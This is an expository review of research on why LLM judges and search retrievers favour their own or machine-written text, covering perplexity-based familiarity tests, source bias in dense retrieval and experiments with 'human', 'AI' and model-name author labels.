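In an invented example, a model gives the four tokens of "the spout pours cleanly" probabilities of 1/2, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/4. Their natural logarithms add up to −5.545. Dividing by four and reversing the sign gives 1.386, so the perplexity is exp(1.386) = 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. If "stroup", a Scots word for a spout, replaces "spout" and gets a probability of only 1/128, the perplexity doubles to 8, assuming the other probabilities stay the same.

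The result depends on the model as well as the text, since a model trained on more Scots would give "stroup" a higher probability. It also depends on the preceding text, because an answer is easier to predict after its question.

### The familiarity hypothesis

A model writes mostly by picking tokens it gives a high probability, so its own text is usually predictable to it. According to the *familiarity hypothesis*, judges favor their own text because they favor predictable text, whether or not they can recognize it as their own.

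The hypothesis could explain both a shared preference for machine text and self-preference. If machine text is predictable to most models, they should all favor it over human text, which would fit Żatuchin's finding that models largely chose the same product descriptions. The hypothesis can explain self-preference only if a text is especially predictable to the model that wrote it. Perplexity figures from one standard model can therefore help explain the shared preference, but testing the hypothesis for self-preference requires figures from each judge.

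In either case, authorship affects the judge's choice through predictability. If authorship has no other effect on the choice, a judge should treat its own text and other text alike when both are equally predictable to it.

### Chatbot answers at equal perplexity

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) ran an early test in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, first released in 2024. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. Eight of those models each judged every pair of answers in both orders.

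The researchers measured bias by how often a judge agreed with the human voters:

bias = agreement when people preferred the judge's answer − agreement when people preferred the other answer

GPT-4 had the highest bias score, 0.520. It agreed with people in 1,852 of the 1,960 pairs where they preferred its answer (0.945), but in only 118 of the 278 pairs where they preferred the other answer (0.425). The bias score is the difference between these two rates.

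The same counts give a much smaller bias by the measure that Chen, Wang and colleagues used. GPT-4 chose its own answer in 89.9% of these pairs and people chose it in 87.6%, a difference of 2.3 points.

Even a perfect judge could score high on the first measure. If GPT-4's answer really were better in 95 of 100 pairs, and voters picked the worse answer 8% of the time, people would prefer GPT-4's answer in about 88 pairs, much as they did in the real data. A perfect judge would agree with over 99% of those votes. But most of the votes against GPT-4 would be mistakes, so the judge would agree with only 38% of them, and its bias score would be about 0.62. The figure of 0.520 alone is therefore weak evidence of self-preference.

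To test the familiarity hypothesis, Wataoka and colleagues calculated each answer's perplexity, which measures how unpredictable the text is to the judge, given the user's request. They grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between their two answers and measured how often the judge and the human voters chose the first answer in each group. For four of the six judges in this test, the judge's choice depended more on perplexity than the human voters' choice did. These four also chose their own answers about as often as other models' answers when the difference in perplexity was similar.

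The hypothesis predicts this result, but the test left out the judge whose self-preference most needed explaining, because the researchers could not obtain perplexity figures for GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. Of the four judges that fit the hypothesis, only Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B had shown a notable self-preference. A third, a chat model built on Pythia, had a slightly negative bias score, even though its own answers were more predictable to it than other models' answers.

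The researchers also tested Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, whose choices depended on perplexity more than people's did. But the dataset contained no human votes on answers by those models, so the researchers could not use this test to compare how the models treated their own text and other text.

### Self-preference among the most predictable answers

Pombal and colleagues ran a similar comparison with nine newer judges whose weights are public. They again divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failed answers by its rate for unrelated models' failed answers. For example, GPT-5's ratio of about 20 on code came from rates of 38% and 1.9%.

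For each judge, the study sorted the answers written by all twelve models into four equal groups by perplexity and recalculated the ratio within each group. It made similar splits by length for all twelve judges and, for the nine open judges, by whether they recognized their own answers.

| Answers compared | Code | Health answers | Simple instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most predictable quarter | 1.48 | 1.03 | 0.94 |
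| Judge identified its own answer | 1.88 | 1.01 | 1.16 |
| Judge did not identify its own answer | 0.72 | 0.78 | 1.09 |
| Shortest quarter of the judge's own answers | 0.90 | 0.96 | 1.07 |
| Longest quarter of the judge's own answers | 5.32 | 1.10 | 1.02 |

If familiarity explained all self-preference, the ratios in the first row would be close to 1. On code, the ratio stayed at 1.48, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.10 to 2.61. The health ratio was only slightly above 1, though its interval (1.01 to 1.06) excludes 1, and the ratio for simple instructions showed no self-preference. The evidence against this explanation comes mainly from code.

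The standard for the health figures is also less reliable. No program can check requirements such as a suitable tone, so the researchers used the majority vote of five models. Every judge's model family had a vote, which probably hides some self-preference. When the researchers removed each judge's family from the vote, the overall ratio for GPT-oss-120B rose from 1.00 to 1.26.

A group containing a quarter of all answers can still cover a wide range of perplexity. For example, the lowest group might run from 1.5 to 3, with a judge's own programs averaging 1.8 and the others averaging 2.6. The judge's own programs would still be more predictable, so familiarity could account for some of the remaining preference. Narrower groups would reduce this problem, but each would contain fewer answers.

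### Too few surprising texts

The other three perplexity groups are of little use because a judge's own text rarely has high perplexity for that judge. In a hypothetical set of 1,200 answers, 100 of them by the judge, each group would contain 300 answers, but 90 of the judge's own might fall in the most predictable group and only one in the least predictable. The ratio for the least predictable group would then depend on a single answer. In the real data, the ratio for code was 17.63 in the third group, with an interval from 0 to 44, and zero in the fourth.

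To compare a model's own text with other text at a given perplexity, an experimenter needs enough of both. When one kind is almost absent, which statisticians call a lack of *overlap*, a larger sample helps only slowly, and a regression estimate relies on extending a trend from elsewhere in the data.

The code results differed more clearly by program length and self-recognition than by perplexity. Pombal and colleagues suggest that longer programs are harder to judge, which could explain why the ratio was so much higher for those programs. The difference by self-recognition fits the idea that judges favor text they recognize as their own, but as in Mahbub and Feng's test, a judge may claim as its own the answers it thinks are correct.

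*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) adds a different kind of evidence against familiarity as an explanation for self-preference. Judges showed no significant self-preference when they compared selections without stylistic cues, although each judge's own selections should have been the most familiar to it.

### Adding perplexity to a regression

Researchers can put perplexity and another possible cause into the same regression instead of grouping texts. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Fairness or Fluency?* to find out why judges often prefer English answers to answers in other languages. Their judges compared a correct and an incorrect answer to a multiple-choice question, with one of the two in English.

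A bare answer can have high perplexity because the model would have phrased it differently. The researchers therefore asked each judge the question first and had GPT-4.1 insert the test answers into the judge's usual phrasing. They then calculated perplexity only on the tokens containing the answer.

When the multilingual judge M-Prometheus-14B compared answers in English and Chinese, its preference had a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 with the difference in log perplexity. Even when that difference was the same, the judge still leaned toward English. Adding language to the regression explained the most extra variation for low-resource languages such as Yoruba and much less for Chinese.

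The same method could test authorship by replacing the language term with one for whether the judge wrote the text. It would share a weakness that Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. If the perplexity figures contain errors, the regression removes only part of the effect of predictability, and the rest can be wrongly attributed to authorship.

### Rewriting documents at different temperatures

None of these tests changed how predictable a text was, but researchers who study search systems have tried to. A *retriever* is a search model that turns a query and a document into lists of numbers and scores how well they match. It scores each document separately, so the order of the documents cannot affect the result. The retrievers in these studies wrote none of the documents, so the studies concern a preference for machine text in general.

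Earlier work found that retrievers often rank a language model's rewrite of a document above the human original, a pattern called *source bias*. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) reproduced this pattern with a retriever called ANCE. On 300 queries about scientific claims, ANCE ranked the relevant human passage first for 15.3% of queries and the language model's rewrite of that passage first for 24.7%.

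Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Perplexity-Trap* that low perplexity causes this preference. They had Llama 2 7B rewrite documents at six temperatures from 0 to 1. *Temperature* controls how often a model departs from its most probable token, and at 0 the model always picks that token. They measured perplexity with BERT, an older model that predicts hidden words from the words on both sides.

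Higher temperatures produced less predictable rewrites, and ANCE gave those rewrites lower average scores. In each of three document collections, the correlation between perplexity and score was below −0.8. To check meaning, three people compared 20 rewrites with their originals at each temperature in each collection. In at least 95% of the pairs, a majority judged the two texts equally relevant to the query.

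This is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of existing texts, because one model wrote all the rewrites from the same originals. But temperature can also change word choice, add mistakes or make sentences less clear. The annotators compared only relevance, so they could have missed such changes.

### What source can and cannot show about perplexity

Rewriting might slightly change a text's meaning, so Wang and colleagues also used two-stage regression. This method relies on an *instrument*, a variable that changes the supposed cause and can affect the outcome only through that cause. For example, if a lottery gives away gym memberships, winning can be an instrument for the effect of exercise on health, provided that winning affects health only by making people exercise more.

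Their instrument was the source of the document, S, which is 1 for a machine rewrite and 0 for a human original:

first stage: predicted perplexity = a + b₁S
second stage: relevance score = c + b₂ × predicted perplexity

Because S has only two values, the first stage simply gives every document the average perplexity of its source. Call these averages P₁ for rewrites and P₀ for originals. The second stage then fits a line to scores at only two values of perplexity. The best-fitting line passes through the average score at each value, R₁ and R₀, so its slope is

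b₂ = (R₁ − R₀)/(P₁ − P₀)

The estimate is the gap in scores divided by the gap in perplexity. Suppose human documents average 12 in perplexity and 0.70 in score, while the rewrites average 8 and 0.74. Then b₂ = 0.04/(−4) = −0.01, so each extra unit of perplexity seems to lower the score by 0.01.

But suppose source also affects the score in another way, perhaps because rewrites are better organized. If β is the true effect of perplexity and δ is the effect of source through everything else, the formula gives

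b₂ = β + δ/(P₁ − P₀)

If perplexity has no effect (β = 0) and better organization adds 0.04 points, the estimate is still −0.01. The regression attributes the whole score gap to perplexity, which is correct only if δ is zero. The data on source alone are not enough to tell whether δ is zero.

An experimenter could replace perplexity with average sentence length. If the two sources differ in sentence length, the regression would give an "effect" of length, and the second stage would produce the same p-value, because predicted length, like predicted perplexity, is just source on a different scale.

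Wang and colleagues assumed that source affects the score only through perplexity. They estimated b₂ for six retrievers on three collections. Sixteen of the 18 estimates were negative, and 10 had a p-value below 0.05: five on general web documents, four on documents about COVID-19 and one on scientific papers.

The two positive estimates, for RoBERTa and ANCE on the COVID-19 documents, mean that the human originals had higher average scores. Yet both retrievers strongly favored machine text when ranking the same collection. A gap in average scores therefore does not always predict which documents rank highest.

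The researchers found that b₂ hardly changed when they used rewrites from different temperatures. However, the perplexity gap between human and machine text hardly changed either, going from 0.44 to 0.43 on the web documents between temperatures of 0 and 0.6. A stronger test would leave out the human originals and compare low-temperature rewrites with high-temperature ones. All the texts would then have the same author, although temperature could still affect the score through mistakes or word choice.

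They also used b₂ to correct each document's score for its perplexity. On the scientific papers, this turned a preference for machine text into a preference for human text in all six retrievers. But a penalty for predictable wording falls mostly on machine text, so it would reduce the preference for machine text whatever caused it.

### Retrievers before and after training

Wang and colleagues describe source bias as inherent in retrievers built on language models. In a simplified mathematical model, they show that changes that make a document's words easier to predict also make it match a relevant query more closely. They assume, among other things, that training for search preserves the connection between a document's internal representation and its words.

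Xion and Nejdl tested whether the bias depends on that training. They gave differently trained versions of the retriever Contriever the same human passages and Llama 2 rewrites, and recorded whether each ranked the relevant human passage or its rewrite first. The queries below come from Natural Questions, a large set of factual questions. MS MARCO is a standard training set of queries and relevant passages.

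| Training on marked query–passage pairs | Human passage first | Machine rewrite first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 19.6% |
| MS MARCO | 25.9% | 32.5% |
| Natural Questions, human passages | 41.7% | 14.6% |
| Natural Questions, machine rewrites | 22.1% | 36.7% |

Every row used the same test passages, so their perplexity to an outside model such as BERT did not change and cannot by itself explain why the preference reversed. The last two rows suggest that retrievers learn to favor the kind of text they train on, which resembles familiarity. But training Contriever on MS MARCO, which consists of human text, still moved it toward machine text.

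Training may also change how predictable a passage is to the retriever itself. To measure this, Xion and Nejdl reattached BERT's word-prediction head to each trained retriever and checked how often the passage with lower perplexity also received the higher relevance score, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. On the scientific claims, the rate was 42.2% for Contriever before training on marked pairs and 46.1% after training on MS MARCO, even though the version trained on MS MARCO favored machine text.

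This test is useful because each pair has nearly the same content and each retriever has its own perplexity figures. Its main weakness is that the reattached part was not trained with the retriever in its new form, so it may estimate predictability badly. Counting agreements also gives a tiny difference in perplexity the same weight as a large one.

In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) suggest why training on human data can lead retrievers to prefer machine text. In MS MARCO, passages marked as relevant tend to have lower perplexity and slightly more specific vocabulary than the rest. Machine text differs from human text in the same two ways, so a retriever that learns to treat these features as signs of relevance will favor machine text.

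They tested this by changing the irrelevant passages used in training. When those passages were relevant to other queries, fluency was a poor clue to relevance, and the preference for machine text was weak, at −0.023 on a scale from −1 (only machine text in the top five results) to 1 (only human text). When they came from the whole collection and closely resembled relevant passages, the preference was stronger, at −0.109. The choice of passages also changes how hard the training is, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of fluency.

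On this account, perplexity may matter as one of several features that retrievers learn to use. Across about 57.6 million pairs of queries and documents, Huang and colleagues found correlations between perplexity and relevance score of only −0.033 to −0.021. The temperature experiment found much stronger correlations, but it used averages for rewrites of the same documents. The two results are compatible because individual documents differ in subject and relevance, which can hide a small effect of wording. Still, even a correlation of −0.033 accounts for only about 0.1% of the variation in scores.

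Length also seems to affect the preference. The machine passages were often shorter than the human ones, and lengthening them changed the size of the preference but not its direction. Source can therefore affect the score through length as well as perplexity, whereas the two-stage regression assumes it does so only through perplexity.

### Matched pairs, changed texts and changed judges

Matching individual texts could remove most of the difference in predictability that remains within broad perplexity groups. For each of a judge's own texts, an experimenter would find a text by someone else that is almost equally predictable to that judge, and discard texts without a match. But the matched texts might be unusual. If a judge's own descriptions have a typical perplexity of 4 and human ones 8, a human description at 4 may be stock phrasing that a seller has copied many times. A judge's choice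 between such texts might be weak evidence of how it judges ordinary descriptions.

Matching also leaves other differences in place, such as length and quality. Changing a text's predictability directly can keep its author and most of its content fixed, and doesn't require finding natural matches. The experimenter must check that the change did not damage the text, as Mahbub and Feng did by showing their synonym edits to people and to other judges.

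A complete experiment would vary authorship and predictability separately, with a more predictable and a less predictable version of both human and machine text. Raising the temperature can make machine text less predictable. It is harder to make human text more predictable, because the easiest way is to have a model rewrite it, which adds a machine author. A human editor could instead replace the words to which the judge assigns the lowest probability.

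An experimenter could also change the judge instead of the texts. They could train a judge to predict the writing of one group of people, without telling it which texts are good, and then test whether it becomes more favorable to new texts by the same group. Xion and Nejdl came close to this when they trained a retriever on machine rewrites, but their training also taught it which passages were relevant. Without training on relevance, a shift in preference would be stronger evidence for an effect of familiarity, because the quality of the new texts would be the same before and after the training.

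## Labels that say "human" or "AI"

An experimenter cannot make a text more or less predictable without changing its words, but can change an author label and leave every word alone. This makes labels easier to isolate than style, quality or predictability. The usual design shows judges the same pairs of human and machine text under three conditions:

| Condition | Label on the human text | Label on the machine text |
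|---|---|---|
| No label | None | None |
| True label | "Human" | "AI" |
| Swapped label | "AI" | "Human" |

Let N, T and S be the shares of comparisons in which the judge picks the machine text with no labels, true labels and swapped labels. Then

label effect = S − T = (N − T) + (S − N)

N − T is how much the machine text's share falls when both texts carry true labels, and S − N is how much it rises when the labels are swapped. The texts are identical in all three conditions, so their style, content and quality cannot by themselves produce a gap between the shares. However, both labels in a pair change together, so the result does not show whether a judge marks down text labelled "AI" or favors text labelled "human".

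### Thirty versions of a bus ride

Haverals and Martin used this design in *The human-authorship halo*, released in 2025 and revised in 2026. Their human texts came from *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book in which the French writer Raymond Queneau tells the same story about a quarrel on a bus in 99 ways. They chose 30 versions from Barbara Wright's English translation, including a sonnet, a haiku and one in Cockney dialect, and had GPT-4 rewrite Queneau's plainest version in each of those 30 styles.

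Judges read a short description of a style and picked the version that matched it better. The 556 people each made five choices under a single condition, so nobody could notice the labels changing. Thirteen models made the same choices three times each. GPT-4, which wrote the AI versions, was not among them, so no model judged its own writing. The true labels were "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4".

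The table shows how often judges picked the machine text. Only models took part in the experiments in the last four rows.

| Judges and labels | No label (N) | True label (T) | Swapped label (S) | N − T | S − N | Label effect (S − T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, original labels | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 7.5 | 6.2 | 13.7 |
| 13 models, original labels | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 19.6 | 14.7 | 34.3 |
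| "A human" and "an award-winning AI" | 49.5% | 41.0% | 60.6% | 8.5 | 11.1 | 19.6 |
| "Human-authored" and "AI-authored" | 49.7% | 39.6% | 62.7% | 10.1 | 13.0 | 23.1 |
| The same labels at temperature 0 | 50.5% | 37.4% | 61.2% | 13.1 | 10.7 | 23.8 |
| 14 judges and 14 writers | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% | 14.6 | 11.2 | 25.8 |

With the original labels, the models' 34.3-point effect is the sum of a 19.6-point loss under true labels and a 14.7-point gain under swapped labels. The difference between those two figures is small enough to be due to chance. All 13 models favored the text labelled human, and so did people, though the effect was much smaller in people.

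The averages combine styles with very different results. Models picked GPT-4's Cockney version in 23.1% of comparisons when it was labeled correctly and in 89.7% when it was labeled as Queneau's. In a style full of hesitations, they picked GPT-4's version about 10% of the time under either label. They never picked it without labels, so their choices in this style seem to have depended on the texts themselves.

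One style, the lipogram, must leave out a chosen letter, which anyone can check. The letter here was "e", and GPT-4's attempt contained nine of them. People picked that text less often when it was labeled human (18.2%) than when it was labeled AI (38.7%), while models picked it more often under the human label (63.9%) than under the AI label (28.9%). Each percentage is based on fewer than 40 verdicts. Language models also process tokens rather than letters, so they may have found the rule hard to check and relied on the label instead.

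### New wording and more writers

The original labels contrasted a celebrated author with a product name, and "written" with "generated", so they differed in more than whether the author was a person or a machine. Haverals and Martin therefore repeated the experiment with a more flattering label for the AI and then with neutral labels. They describe the results as comparable to the original, but the effects were 19.6 and 23.1 points, about a third or more below the original 34.3. Part of the original effect probably came from the wording of the labels, perhaps from Queneau's name. The finding that models are 2.5 times as sensitive to labels as people also applies only to that wording.

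The larger experiment, in the last row, added GPT-4 to the other 13 models. Each of the 14 rewrote the story in all 30 styles and judged all 420 rewrites against Queneau's versions under every condition. Leaving out any one writing model gave a label effect of 25.5 to 26.4 points, and leaving out any one judge gave 23.6 to 27.1 points. The effect therefore seems to depend more on which model judges than on which model wrote the machine text. Among the judges, Cohere's Command R showed the largest label effect, averaging 54.8 points.

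The models also briefly explained each choice. Haverals and Martin compared 5,846 pairs of these explanations, in which the same judge assessed the same two texts, once with true labels and once with swapped ones. The judge's choice changed in 32.5% of the pairs. Together with the net effect of 25.8 points, this implies that about 29% of choices moved toward the text labelled human and about 3% away from it.

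The judges' reasons changed along with their choices. Claude Sonnet 4 praised Queneau's invented words, such as "astrohelicoptering", when the text was labeled human, and called them excessive when it was labeled AI. When both explanations discussed how well the texts followed a formal rule, the judge reversed its argument in 30.1% of cases, compared with only 9.0% for arguments about clarity. The models wrote these explanations after choosing, so they are better evidence of how a judge justifies a verdict than of what caused it.

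### Did the models know the book?

Queneau's book is famous, and the models may have trained on it. The instructions also named Queneau as the author of the base story in every condition, even the one without labels. A judge could therefore have worked out which text was Queneau's without a label.

If a judge recognized Queneau's text in the unlabelled condition, the recognition would act like a true label and pull N toward T. In the swapped condition, recognition would expose the labels as false, which would lower S and make the total label effect look too small. A judge that always recognized the text and ignored the labels would give the same share in all three conditions, so the large gaps between the shares show that this did not usually happen. Partial recognition could still have changed how the total effect divides into a loss under true labels and a gain under swapped ones.

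Of the human participants, 8.3% had read the book and another 23.0% had heard of it, but their familiarity did not explain the result. To check whether the models recognized the book, an experimenter could ask each one to name the author of every unlabelled passage. Using unpublished human texts would avoid the problem.

### Crossing the true author with the label

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Label Effects*, varied the true author and the label separately in a factorial design. They took 150 health questions with answers by professionals and had GPT-4o write its own answers of similar length and format. Any answer could carry a human label or an AI label, whoever had written it. Forty people each rated their trust in 12 answers on a scale from 1 to 5:

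| Answer written by | Human label | AI label | Effect of the human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 3.67 | 3.56 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o | 3.92 | 3.78 | 0.14 |
| Difference | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.03 |

The human label raised trust by about 0.13 points on average, and GPT-4o's answers scored about 0.24 points higher than the professionals'. The two effects hardly interacted. Because the difference between the texts was larger than the effect of the label, people trusted GPT-4o's answers more than the professionals' even when both were labeled correctly (3.78 against 3.67).

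Eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, did the same task, and all of them rated an answer higher when it was labeled as human. Most of these differences were statistically significant. All eight also rated GPT-4o's answers above the professionals'. Sun and colleagues relate this to models' preference for their own output, but GPT-4o was the only judge that had written any of the answers. The other seven showed a preference for machine text, which the content of the answers may explain as well as their style.

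The models rated each answer separately, so this design can also help show which label has more effect. In a follow-up, Sun and colleagues replaced the author label with the meaningless "[TAG]". The models' ratings were then closer to those under the human label than to those under the AI label, so the AI label seems to lower trust more than the human label raises it.

The researchers also measured attention in six open models. Attention is the weight a model gives to each earlier token when it produces the next one. They compared the average weight on the label's tokens with the average on the answer's tokens. The label received more attention per token, especially when it said "human". Eye-tracking showed a similar pattern in people, who looked more at the label when it said "human" and more at the answer when the label said "AI".

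However, the meaningless tag often drew the most attention, so heavy attention to a label is weak evidence that the label's meaning determines the rating. The models' uncertainty about which rating to give followed the meaning more closely. It was highest under the AI label and similar under the human label and the tag. Sun and colleagues treat both measurements as correlates of the label effect and do not claim that they explain it.

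### Labels that change the question

A plain "human" or "AI" label can have almost no effect. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models each write 50 statements on each of 24 contested topics. Each model then rated its agreement with all 4,800 statements under ten conditions, producing 192,000 ratings. One condition gave no source, and others attributed the statement to "a person", to a person from China, France or the United States, or to a language model. The human labels were all false because models had written the statements.

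Compared with no label, the general "LLM" label lowered average agreement by 0.85 points out of 100 for Mistral, 0.53 for DeepSeek Reasoner and 0.34 for Grok 2, but raised it by 0.60 for OpenAI's o3-mini. The label "a person" moved each model's average in the same direction. In the University of Zurich's press release about the study, *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, Spitale refers to "a built-in distrust of machine-generated content", but differences this small only weakly support that description.

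Nationality mattered much more. When the label said "a person from China", DeepSeek's agreement fell by 6.18 points overall and by 24.43 points on international politics. Its agreement with a statement in favor of Taiwan's independence was 85% when the label said "a person" and 0% when it said "a person from China". The explanation it generated was that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle. Grok 2's agreement with a call for universal public health care fell from 95% to 0% when the supposed author was American. In such cases, the model seems to have rated whether the statement suited its supposed author instead of whether it agreed with the statement.

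In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people and three models to rate the logic of news comments, half of which contained a fallacy. People gave the faulty comments an average of 3.35 out of 5 when they were labeled as written by a human, and 2.53 when they were labeled as written by an AI. "Human with AI assistance" had almost the same effect as "human" (3.37), and "AI with human assistance" was close to "AI" (2.59). The labels hardly affected people's ratings of the sound comments.

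The three models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed no significant difference in their ratings between any two labels. In the health study, however, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given higher trust ratings under the human label. The different questions in the two studies may explain the different results. A reader can reasonably consider who wrote a health answer when deciding whether to trust it, but an argument's validity doesn't depend on its author. The human label shown to people in the health study also read "Human Professionals", which suggests medical expertise as well as human authorship.

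### Why labels favor humans and unlabelled text favors machines

In the product study by Laurito and colleagues, judges strongly preferred machine text without labels. The labelled experiments mostly find that judges favor whatever text carries a human label. These results are compatible because they estimate different effects. In a simple model, t is the pull of the machine text itself, c is the pull of the labels toward whichever text is called human, and σ again turns a number into a probability:

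no label: N = σ(t)
true label: T = σ(t − c)
swapped label: S = σ(t + c)

An unlabelled comparison estimates only t. Comparing swapped labels with true ones estimates c, regardless of which text the judge prefers. With the neutral labels in the Queneau experiment, t was close to zero and c was about 0.47.

Suppose labels had just as strong an effect on judgments of product descriptions. Without labels, judges picked GPT-4's descriptions 89% of the time, which gives t = 2.09. True labels would then lower the share to about 83%, and swapped labels would raise it to about 93%. The value of c may well differ between literary style and shopping, but the example shows that a judge can favor human labels and still usually choose machine text that is correctly labeled.

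As with the bias scores of Chen, Wang and colleagues, an equally strong label influence changes the share less when the judge already has a strong preference, here by 9 percentage points instead of 23. Label effects in percentage points are therefore hard to compare between tasks unless the shares without labels are similar.

### Belief and expectation

A false label may have little effect on a judge that does not believe it. Nahar and colleagues asked participants afterwards which label they had seen, and the main result held among those who answered correctly. These participants had noticed the label but may still have doubted it. Asking a model the same question would be even less informative, because the model can reread the label in its prompt.

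If judges often recognized false labels, swapped labels should move their choices less than true labels do. In the Queneau experiments, swapped labels had the smaller effect in three of the five comparisons with models and the larger effect in the other two. Those results show no consistent sign of disbelief, although a few judges could still have doubted some labels.

A prominent label can also reveal what the experiment is about. A model trained to avoid bias might ignore the label, while another might choose the text labelled human because that seems to be the expected answer. Haverals and Martin favor the second explanation for their results, since training on human preferences rewards models for deferring to people. Nahar and colleagues told both people and models about the labels at the start. This may have led the models to discount the labels, which could help explain why they had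 so little effect.

Popov put author names in filenames, where they are less conspicuous, but a judge may overlook them. An experimenter could show the same label at several levels of prominence. If the effect disappeared only when the label was most obvious, the judge might be correcting for a bias it would otherwise show.

### Labels for partners in a game

Experimenters can adapt the three-condition design to games by replacing the text with a partner's moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each player receives 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 5 points and the other player receives none. The experimenter tells the player that the partner is a person or an AI, and keeps the partner's moves the same in either case.

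Keeping the partner's moves the same under both labels is harder over several rounds. If the partner always copies the player's previous move, a label that makes the player defect once will make the partner defect in the next round. The player may then retaliate, which makes a small initial effect grow. The partner's moves then differ between labels even though its strategy is the same. To avoid this, the experimenter can script every move in advance or compare only the first round.

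In *When Trust Collides* (2025), people always played with a language model, but the researchers introduced it as a human, a rule-based program or a language model. This design changes the label while keeping the kind of partner constant, although the partner's moves could still depend on how each person played.

*Playing Against the Machine* (2026) compared people who played against a language model with people who played against each other, using the same software and payoffs. The groups differed in both their actual partners and their beliefs about those partners. Language models behave very differently from humans in such games, so a difference between the groups could come from how the partner behaved or from what the player believed the partner was.

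Experiments can also have models play trust games, in which one player decides how much to entrust to another. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) cites earlier research that found partner-related biases in these games. To test labels strictly, an experimenter would give a model the same scripted history of moves each time, change only the partner's label ("a human", "an AI" or "a copy of you"), and record the model's next move.

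The "copy" label creates a further difficulty because it says something about what the partner will probably do. Suppose the player believes that a copy will make the same choice with probability q, and treats its own choice as evidence of the copy's. With the payoffs above, the expected points are

cooperate: 3q
defect: q + 5(1 − q)

Cooperation is better when q is above 5/7, or about 71%. A model could therefore cooperate with a copy to increase its own score, without favoring copies of itself. The labels "human" and "AI" can also change what a player expects its partner to do, though less precisely. The experimenter can remove this influence by telling the player what the partner has already chosen. If the model still cooperates more under one label than another, its expectations about the partner's move in that round cannot be the reason.

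## Labels that say "your own" or name a model

An author label can also name a particular model or mark a text as the judge's own. A judge that scores a text higher under its own name may favor anything labeled as its own. It may also have learned from its training data to associate that name with good work. This second possibility is a reputation effect, and other judges could have learned the same association. *BiasScope* (2026) uses "compassion fade" for a related bias, in which a judge assesses the same text differently depending on whether it carries a famous model's name or an anonymous one.

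### Three names on the same blog posts

Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write short blog posts for the same ten titles. The same models then picked the best post for each title and rated every post, with no labels, with true labels and with two sets of false labels. The false sets rotated the names, so each post carried each model's name once across the three labeled conditions.

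The table shows how often each judge picked its own posts.

| Judge | No label | Under its own name | Under another name |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 50.0% | 44.7% | 25.8% ("Gemini") |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.3% | 11.3% | 51.4% ("Claude") |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7% | 60.0% | 54.2% ("ChatGPT"), 18.5% ("Gemini") |

Only Claude picked its own posts more often under its own name than without labels. Gemini mostly stopped picking its own posts when they were labeled "Gemini", but picked them again when they were labeled "Claude". Claude also picked its own posts more often under the name "ChatGPT" than without labels, and a preference for its own name cannot explain that increase. Most of the pattern fits a shared view among the judges that "Claude" is a good name and "Gemini" is a bad one.

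Saraf and colleagues say that judges in the first false labelling favored posts they believed to be their own. But the two vote shares the paper cites, 51.4% and 54.2%, are for judges' own posts under another model's name. The informativeness ratings are better evidence that judges favor their own name, because they rose by 8 to 10 points out of 100 when a post falsely carried the judge's name.

The shares also exaggerate the effect of any single label. Only one post can win each title, so a post can lose votes because a rival is labeled "Claude". Posts don't compete with each other for ratings, which moved by at most 12 points. With only ten titles and no confidence intervals, the smaller differences may be due to chance.

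### Names that have no reputation

A code-review experiment from September 2026 added an invented submitter name as a control. It used 63 pairs of short Python programs, identical except for a bug planted in one of each pair. Three open models, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, had to either merge a program or test it first. Their instructions said that a test would take three minutes and that merging a bug would waste two hours. For each program, only the submitter's name changed. The outcome measure was the probability of merging, calculated from the model's token probabilities.

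The experimenter also translated the instructions into Polish and Chinese, leaving the code and the name line unchanged. The table shows how much each kind of name changed Qwen's probability of merging, compared with no name. Each figure for Qwen's own family is the sum of two published differences.

| Submitter's name | English | Polish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | +0.077 | −0.021 | −0.031 |
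| Known model from another family | +0.100 | −0.010 | +0.015 |
| Model from Qwen's own family | +0.044 | −0.005 | +0.004 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +0.189 | +0.031 | +0.080 |

In English, Qwen was more likely to merge code labeled with its own family's names than code with no name, but meaningless invented names raised the probability by about 0.03 more. The apparent mild self-preference therefore disappears when the comparison is with invented names. Compared with no name, "Claude Opus 4.6" raised the probability by 0.189, of which about 0.08 came from having a name at all and about 0.11 from that particular name.

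In Polish and Chinese, an invented name made Qwen slightly less likely to merge, and Qwen was more likely to merge under its own family's names than under invented ones. Testing only the English prompt would therefore give the wrong sign for self-preference in the other two languages. The bonus for Claude's name was positive in all three languages, though its size varied.

The three judges ranked the names differently. Of the 12 model families, gpt-oss was most lenient toward its own, OpenAI's. Qwen was least lenient toward its own, and Gemma ranked its own, Google's, near the middle. Each judge's ranking was fairly stable when the experimenter split the data in half, so the differences were not just noise. Only one of the three judges favored its own family most, which is weak evidence of self-preference, because at least one would do so about 23% of the time if all three ranked the families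 at random.

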